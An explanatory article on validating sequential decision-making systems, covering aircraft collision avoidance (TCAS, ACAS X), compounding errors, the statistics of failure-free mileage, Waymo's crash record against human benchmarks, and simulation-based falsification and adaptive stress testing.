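# Validating systems that make decisions over time, and the case for safety cases

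## Systems that decide over time, and what it means to validate them

A sequential decision-making system is a machine or program that acts repeatedly in a changing world, where each action affects the situation it faces next. Aircraft collision avoidance systems, driverless cars and software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer are examples. Before people rely on such a system, they need grounds for believing that it will behave acceptably outside the laboratory. Safety validation is the branch of engineering that tries to provide those grounds, using operating records, simulation, mathematical proof and monitoring in service.

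A well-documented example from aviation is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. It is the last layer of protection, most active in the final minute, after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes TCAS's logic as a large collection of if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advice in a numerical table computed beforehand from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold.

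### A collision problem in miniature

Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray reduce this task to a toy problem in *Policy Validation*, a chapter of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). Another aircraft, the intruder, approaches head-on at a constant horizontal speed. The system can give no advice, advise a climb at 5 metres per second, or advise a descent at the same rate. The state is a description of the situation complete enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. Here it consists of the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advice, and the time left until the two aircraft meet. The system fails if the intruder is within 50 metres vertically when that time reaches zero. Changing the advice also carries a penalty, one hundredth of that for a collision, because a system that keeps reversing itself is of little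 use to a pilot.

The textbook's companion page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, models the physics in steps of one second. Advice can change the vertical rate by only 1 metre per second at each step. A random push also adds 2 metres per second to the vertical rate with probability ¼, subtracts 2 with probability ¼, and otherwise does nothing. This push is a disturbance, meaning anything in the environment or the sensors that the system does not control and that can drive it towards failure. In real flight, disturbances include gusts, altimeter errors, slow pilots and the other aircraft's manoeuvres.

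A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. The chapter compares two policies. One comes from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of meeting to find the best action in every state. The other is a rule of thumb that applies when the vertical gap is under 50 metres and fewer than 30 seconds remain. It advises a climb if the aircraft is above the intruder and a descent if it is not. Running either policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

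Suppose there are no random pushes and the aircraft is 100 metres below the intruder, climbing at 5 metres per second, with 20 seconds to go. It is heading straight for the meeting point. The rule of thumb gives no advice until the gap falls below 50 metres, when 9 seconds remain. The aircraft needs 5 of those seconds to stop climbing, and it ends 36 metres below the intruder, which counts as a failure. Advice to descend, given at the 20-second mark, would have left a gap of about 145 metres. The rule fails because it ignores vertical rate, even though "descend when you are below" looks sensible as a single piece of advice.

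### From trajectories to a probability of failure

Because disturbances are random, one policy can produce a great many trajectories. The probability of any particular trajectory τ is the probability of its initial state times the probability of each transition that follows:

P(τ) = b(s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here b(s₁) is the probability that the encounter begins in state s₁, and T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the probability of moving to state s₂ after action a₁ in state s₁. The policy affects the trajectory's probability through the actions it chooses. In the toy problem, once the starting state is fixed, a 40-second trajectory with no pushes has probability (½)⁴⁰, a little under one in a trillion, and no other trajectory is more likely. The probability of a single trajectory is therefore almost useless as a measure of risk, which depends on the combined probability of all the trajectories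 that fail.

A failure is a trajectory that violates a safety property, which is a precise statement that a certain bad event never occurs along a trajectory. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The survey distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. A single recorded trajectory is enough to show that a safety property has been violated, but showing that a liveness property has been violated takes a formal argument, because the good event might still happen later.

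The failure probability then has a compact definition. Let the indicator 1{τ fails} equal 1 for a failure and 0 for any other trajectory. Its expected value is

P(failure) = E[1{τ fails}] = Σ 1{τ fails} × P(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. For the dynamic-programming policy, simulation puts this at roughly 3 in 10,000. The figure depends on the policy, on the assumed starting states and on the assumed disturbances, and a change in any of them can move it.

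### Verification and validation

Verification, as Corso and colleagues use the term, means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it fulfils its intended purpose in its operational domain, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and task in which it is meant to work. A programmer could implement the rule of thumb above without bugs and verify every line, and the aircraft would still end up 36 metres below the intruder.

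The requirements may also have been right once but gone out of date. Katz and colleagues recount that the TCAS design rests on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s. As traffic grew, the system began to issue many nuisance alerts, particularly in the crowded airspace around airports. This could happen without a software malfunction because the operational domain had changed, and repeating the original verification would probably not have revealed the problem.

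### Why behaviour over time is harder to validate than a single prediction

By contrast, the developers of a program that labels X-ray images can test it on images it has never processed from the same hospitals and expect the measured error rate to hold in use, because the label on one image does not affect which image arrives next. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions help determine which states it meets later.

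Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify how mistakes can compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They consider a policy that learns by copying an expert and errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If errors didn't affect later states, the expected number of mistakes over T steps would be Tε. In the worst case it can grow as T²ε, because the first mistake may lead the policy into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it keeps making mistakes until the end. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and T at 1,000, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and up to 100 in the worst case. A simple model in which every step after the first mistake is also a mistake gives about 48.

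This is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how often practice comes near it. The same paper proves that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T when training covers the states the policy reaches and the expert could recover quickly from the policy's errors. For physical control the theory can look worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the underlying system damps out small perturbations. They also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the difficulty. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot experiments, where compounding errors mattered a good deal with 100 demonstrations but had only a modest influence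 with 200 or more. So a low error rate on recorded expert behaviour may or may not carry over to deployment, and finding out requires running the policy and looking at the states it reaches.

A second difficulty is that a safety property describes the system and its environment together. "The car shall not collide with pedestrians" is a statement about pedestrians as well as the car. The benefit of TCAS likewise depends on the other aircraft and on the crews. According to the modelling studies that Katz and colleagues cite, the same equipment cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice, and the two aircraft collided. No test of the device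 alone could have ruled that out, because the outcome depended on what the people around it did.

There are also too many possible sequences of events to simulate them all. If any of 10 disturbances can occur at each of 40 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Even the toy problem, with three possible pushes per second, has 3⁴⁰ sequences over 40 seconds, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer simulating a billion sequences per second would need about 385 years to run them all.

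Exact analysis is sometimes possible despite counts this large. Many sequences pass through the same states, so in the toy problem a computer can work backwards over a grid of states and calculate the collision probability from each one, to the accuracy of the grid, without listing any trajectories. This is feasible because only four quantities describe the state. With ten grid values per quantity, four quantities give 10,000 states, while twenty would give 10²⁰. The designers of ACAS X had to limit the number of quantities for the same reason. In the version that advises climbs and descents, they reduced all horizontal motion to the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A busy street with cyclists, signals and parked vans cannot be described to a driverless car in so few quantities.

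### Small errors and the trouble with multiplying them

Small risks also accumulate over time. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and the steps are independent. It gets through 1,000 steps with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so roughly 9.5% of runs fail. An attractive shortcut, then, is to measure the reliability of single steps and multiply.

The shortcut is valid only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are, because they share sensors, weather, software and the designers' misconceptions. Suppose one flight in 10,000 takes off with a faulty altimeter that causes an error at every step, and nothing else goes wrong. The error rate per step is still 1 in 10,000, but only 0.01% of flights fail, rather than 9.5%. Multiplication overestimates the risk in this case, but it underestimates the risk when an accident requires two safeguards to fail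 together. If each safeguard fails once in 10,000 times, independence implies that both fail together once in 100 million. If every failure has a common cause that disables both, they fail together once in 10,000 times.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that might complete a dangerous task in several stages. If each of two stages succeeds with probability r, and one hidden factor decides whether both succeed, the agent completes the task with probability r, whereas multiplication would predict r². A limit on the average success rate at each stage therefore does not limit the risk of the whole task. The paper's guarantee requires the stronger condition that the limit holds after every possible history, and the paper notes that its tests of separate stages cannot check this.

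Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without intermediate reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier answers. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, so the extent to which earlier errors cause later ones depends on the system's design and has to be measured for each system.

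Failure rates over long tasks are also hard to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does. If some tasks are easier than others, the runs that last longest will mostly be on the easier ones, so the average risk will appear to fall even when it stays constant within each task.

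The natural thing to validate is therefore the whole trajectory. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues this for AI agents, where a final answer can look correct after an unsafe intermediate step. But there are too many trajectories to test them all, and their probabilities depend on an environment that engineers know only in part. The teams behind ACAS X responded by combining simulated encounters, mathematical analysis, scripted test flights, a nine-month trial in ordinary operations, and monitoring of the advice that the equipment issues in service. Industries that have to defend such a combination often write it up as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Whether that effort is necessary depends on whether any one method can justify deployment by itself.

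## What miles and hours of operation can show

The most direct evidence about a system is its record of use. If a driverless car has covered a million miles without hurting anyone, that is some evidence that it is safe, and a short calculation gives the strength of that evidence.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each trial, where a trial is one flight, one encounter or one mile, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a run long enough that a system with failure probability p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

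(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n has to be about 3/p. To support the claim that the collision avoider in the toy problem fails in at most 3 encounters in 10,000, a tester would need 10,000 encounters without a collision.

Such a run gives "95% confidence" that the failure probability is below p, meaning that a system with a failure probability of p or higher would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how confident the engineers were before the test.

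At 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate a decade ago, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and at 1.34 the requirement falls to 224 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person dies during those miles, the requirement rises to about 435 million.

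Even a car safer than the average driver would often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. The chance of passing is 5% for a car exactly as safe as the average driver, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe.

A run with no failures also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count of N rare events is about 1.96/√N. At human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. If a car is actually 20% safer than human drivers, its developer needs 11 to 13 billion miles, depending on the approximation, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating some improvement. For a car that is only 5% safer, the developer needs more than 200 billion miles.

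Kalra and Paddock used calculations of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. They estimated that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

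Bishop (2016), in a mailing-list thread titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, questioned whether deaths were the right thing to count, because seat belts and airbags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal and will still be there in driverless cars. He read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough for crashes of any severity, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year. The rule of three gives a similar distance of 0.9 million crash-free miles, based on about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in US police records. Paddock and Bishop were each right about their own question, and the distance needed depends almost entirely on how rare the event is. But a machine could crash less often than human drivers and still kill more people per crash, so a low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the new system's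 crashes are no more deadly than theirs.

### One failure in a billion hours

The target in aviation is much harder to meet. A failure that would destroy an aircraft must usually have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running continuously in parallel would still need about 340 years.

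Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued on such grounds that testing alone cannot establish reliability at this level. Butler and Finelli also argued that redundant software does not avoid the problem. If two teams write separate versions and test each for 300,000 hours to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives at most one joint failure in 10 billion hours. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing by experiment that the two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours again takes 3 billion hours. The software may in fact be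 that reliable, but on this argument nobody can establish that by running it.

### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that p is fixed, but developers of driverless cars keep changing the software. Strictly, the miles an old version drove are evidence only about that version, so the count restarts at zero with each update.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was driving over 4 million miles a week when it published the results for its first 170 million miles. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 69 weeks. A release that stayed in service for eight weeks would cover 32 million miles. If nobody died in that time, we could rule out only death rates above 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is between eight and nine times the human rate.

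Waymo pools data from all its software releases in its published results, because smaller groups would have less statistical power and because researchers commonly pool several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooled figures can show whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but a bad update is hard to detect in them. Waymo's driverless cars have had about 183 injury crashes. A release that doubled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles would have added about 7, too few to stand out in the total.

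Waymo responds that it assesses each new configuration against acceptance criteria before release, and that the road record then tests the method of assessment. The accumulated miles are therefore evidence about the company's process for deciding when software is ready, and only indirectly about today's software. This inference is reasonable for small changes that pass through an unchanged process, but weaker for a new set of sensors or a redesigned driving model, because the process is untested on changes like these.

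### When the conditions change

Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop with one qualification, that the million miles would have to be "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers. That is difficult to arrange. The cities in Waymo's results get no appreciable snow, so the results contain no evidence about driving in it. The results also exclude freeways, where the company says it has too few miles for a comparison.

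Crash rates depend heavily on location, even for human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as high. If a developer gathered all its miles in Phoenix and then moved to San Francisco, its Phoenix crash rate would be a poor forecast of its rate there.

### When the count changes

A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires operators of automated vehicles to report even crashes far too minor for most people to call the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes reported under the order for *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported only 22% of them. Human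 drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those that cause injury.

Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet of average drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous as average if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

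The definitions used to count crashes also change. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the company counted injuries of unknown severity from October 2024 and later corrected eight injury crashes that a data file had mislabelled. In 2025, after NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, Waymo announced that it would drop its comparison of all property-damage crashes. An early study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, and the current figure is 0.67. Since both the definition and the mix of cities have changed, the increase does not by itself mean that the cars drive worse.

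Crash counts miss some dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. The crashes they include may also be hard to interpret. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Palo Alto in which a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was running a red light. The cyclist hit the side of the car, and the article notes that the collision might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

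### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same types of road. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

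On this basis, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The reductions vary considerably by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
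| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement, as expected if most of them involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, the differences in head-on collisions (9 observed, 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 observed, 30 expected) are not significant.

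Waymo plots its confidence intervals in charts, but approximate ones can be calculated from its counts. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,024, which gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, it had about 3 where 58 were expected, and the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%. A few more cases would noticeably change the second estimate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and marks cases as unknown while the report is missing, so more could be added.

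These intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash counts. An unsuitable benchmark would bias the result no matter how many miles the cars drove.

The results have been steady across editions. At 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% for serious injuries, 82% for airbag deployments and 82% for all injuries. The edition at 170 million miles reported 92%, 83% and 82%. These totals are cumulative, so a recent decline in safety would take time to appear in them.

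### Deaths

The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that the rule of three requires for deaths, but Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths. It says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes fatal crashes in the category of serious injury or worse.

Teoh and colleagues' data help to show how near such a result might be. They found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Human-driven vehicles in the same urban areas were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, so an average driver would be expected to have 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about 6. One fatal crash or none would then point to a real reduction, but three would not. A very large reduction could therefore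 be confirmed fairly soon, while a modest one would still take billions of miles.

### What outside researchers find and dispute

Waymo's own researchers developed these methods. Several of their studies have passed peer review, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Even so, critics have called for more independent evaluation (Quartz, 2026).

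The preprint by Teoh and colleagues is the best recent attempt to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. They discarded the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported and kept the doubtful ones, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

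The estimates for smaller categories were much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but the interval for being hit from behind ranged from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. The estimate for crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes and was compatible with a range from a 62% reduction to almost four times the human rate. In Austin, the overall rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Waymo's later data, which cover over five times the mileage, point to clear reductions in injuries, both among cyclists and in Austin.

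This check may not be fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily, and the crash descriptions come from the operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model agreed in only 7. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. People may read more carefully than the model did, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text.

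There is a larger discrepancy between the two human benchmarks in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, its benchmark there is 4.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the institute's 1.27. The two benchmarks are the same in Phoenix, at 1.33, and close in Los Angeles, at 1.69 and 1.73. Most of the San Francisco gap probably comes from geography, because the institute's figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice seems closer to the real conditions. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's overall benchmark predicts, so the headline figure depends heavily on this geographic weighting. With the institute's San Francisco rate, corrected for unreported injuries, the overall reduction would be about 71% instead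 of 82%.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a driverless taxi between fares has nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang looked at crashes above a severity threshold and found that 28% of those involving several companies' driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the automated vehicle was occupied, the share was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. It makes sense to include this effect for a city that wants fewer injuries on its streets, but to remove it for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver, who doesn't benefit from other cars being empty.

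Applying all of these doubts at once, under deliberately harsh assumptions, shrinks Waymo's reduction in injuries from 82% to roughly a third. This calculation assumes that human drivers report every injury crash, uses the institute's lower rate for San Francisco, and scales up Waymo's injuries as if every car had been occupied. The doubts affect the airbag results much less, because those results include no correction for unreported crashes, a Waymo's own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the benchmark differs less between cities. Even against the lowest city benchmark, that of Los Angeles, Waymo's overall rate would be 76% lower. There is therefore strong evidence that these cars have fewer substantial crashes on city streets than the average human driver, but the exact size of the reduction in injuries is less certain.

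More miles will not settle the dispute over whether the average driver is the right standard. The human figures include people who were drunk, distracted or speeding, and Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below theirs does not make a system "safe". The UN's Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 implementing act set a stricter standard for approving automated vehicles. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that both define unreasonable risk as a level above that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nobody knows how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way.

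Insurance claims allow a partial test against a group that is safer than drivers overall. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than among all drivers and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent models with modern driver-assistance features. The gap is only slightly smaller for the newer cars, but their drivers can still be drunk or distracted.

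None of this applies to other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, and the United States has no national requirement to publish it.

### Why the evidence comes late

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove about 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Its benchmark for human drivers in the city is about 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or 0.007 expected crashes over that distance. Having no such crashes in 2020 would therefore have been almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the benchmark. It had driven just over 28 million in Phoenix by the end of 2024. By then, members of the public had been riding in the cars, and walking and cycling around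 them, for four years.

Waymo accordingly describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and bases the decision to release new software on its safety case. Driving with a human supervisor can begin earlier, but the supervisor takes over when a situation looks dangerous. The record therefore reflects the car and the supervisor together, and someone still has to work out what the car would have done alone.

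## What simulation and the search for failures can show

Engineers can rerun a situation in a simulator to find out what a car would have done without its supervisor. They can also simulate encounters that no vehicle in the fleet has met yet, without putting anyone at risk. To do so they need a model of the environment and a disturbance model, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence of gusts, sensor errors or moves by other drivers. The methods that Corso and colleagues survey treat the system as a black box. A test program feeds it disturbances and records what happens, without using knowledge of how the system reaches its decisions.

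### Three tasks

Let x be a sequence of disturbances, f(x) the trajectory that results when the system meets them, and ψ the set of trajectories that satisfy the safety property. Falsification is the search for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability p(x) under the disturbance model:

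maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure-probability estimation computes the same expected value as before, now written in terms of disturbances:

P(failure) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

A single failure is useful for debugging, but for many systems some failure always exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Engineers therefore want to know which failures are likely. In the toy collision problem, a push in a given direction is half as likely as no push, so every push halves the probability of the sequence. From a given starting state, the most likely collision is the one with the fewest pushes.

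A system's total risk depends on all its possible failures, not just the most likely one. Suppose one system has a single possible failure, with probability 10⁻⁹, and another has a million different failures, each with probability 10⁻¹². The first system's most likely failure is a thousand times more probable than the second's, but the first system is a thousand times safer overall. *Policy Validation* suggests that engineers can feel more confident in a policy if its most likely failure is extremely implausible. That is reasonable as a first check, but a decision to approve a system requires its total probability of failure.

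### Measuring how close a trajectory came to failure

The simplest way to falsify a system is to try random disturbances, but this is impractical when failures are rare. A search works better if it uses robustness, a number that measures how close a trajectory comes to violating the safety property. Robustness is positive when the trajectory satisfies the property and negative when the system has failed. A positive value close to zero means the trajectory nearly violated the property.

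For the earlier rule about keeping aircraft 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically, the robustness is

ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100),

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The maximum appears because either distance alone is enough to keep the aircraft apart, and the minimum because the rule must hold at every moment. If the worst moment has the aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 140 feet vertically, the robustness is 40. A gust that reduces the vertical distance to 90 feet at that moment lowers it to −10, which is a failure.

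Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, uses such a score to guide its search. The program runs the simulator with a random disturbance sequence, then alters the sequence slightly and runs it again. If the robustness fell, the program keeps the new sequence. If the robustness rose, the program keeps the new sequence with probability exp(−β × increase), so a larger β makes it keep fewer of these sequences. If it never kept them, the search could get stuck at a near miss that no small alteration makes worse, even though a quite different sequence would cause a collision. The program continues until the robustness falls below zero.

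The score can also guide the search poorly. While the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the formula gives 2,500 whether the vertical distance is 90 feet or 10, so the score gives no guidance about altitude. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate robustness in this way. Rescaling the variables helps, but the engineers may not know their ranges beforehand.

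### Adaptive stress testing

Simulated annealing alters whole sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and several co-authors introduced in 2015, builds the sequence one step at a time. At each step a learning algorithm chooses the next disturbance, the simulator advances, and the algorithm receives a reward:

- before the end of the run, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in the current state;
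- at the end, a fixed bonus R ≥ 0 if the system has failed;
- at the end, −d if it has not, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

The algorithm tries to maximise the total. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. Suppose that in the toy problem R is zero and a run lasts 40 seconds. A run with two pushes that misses by 60 metres scores −89.1. A collision that takes six pushes scores −31.9, and one that takes four scores −30.5. The miss distance guides the search towards a collision, and the probabilities then guide it towards a more likely one.

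Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing it. The prototypes were compiled programs that did not expose their internal state, so the algorithm could not save a promising situation and return to it. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the algorithm could return to any situation by replaying the seeds that had led to it.

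It chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. Each run starts at the root of a tree whose branches are the seeds tried so far. The algorithm follows the branch with the highest total of average reward and a bonus for rarely tried branches, and it occasionally adds a new branch. When it reaches a point not yet in the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

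The search covered 100 two-aircraft encounters, with up to 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision (a violation of the same separation rule) in 18 of them. Random simulation of these encounters found none in the same computing time. In a set of 100 three-aircraft encounters, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25. The starting positions were ones likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm then chose the disturbances to cause one, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

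In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advice, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Other cases required manoeuvres so abrupt that pilots would hardly ever make them. The three-aircraft search found a more serious problem. Collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. Each then got the same instruction, and following it produced no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

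Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel to look for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They found such failures from 10 of 2,700 starting situations. The reverse search found cases where only TCAS failed from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The researchers found the comparison reassuring, but it is weak evidence about relative risk, because the number of failures a search finds also depends on how easy they are to find. The comparison was mainly useful for showing the designers the trade-offs they had made. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

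### Estimating a small probability

The third task needs a different approach. *Policy Validation* estimates the optimised policy's failure probability as 3 in 10,000, based on 3 collisions in 10,000 direct simulations. The standard error of such an estimate is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes (1 for a collision and 0 otherwise) and n is the number of simulations. Here σ is 0.0173, so the standard error is 0.000173, or about 58% of the estimate.

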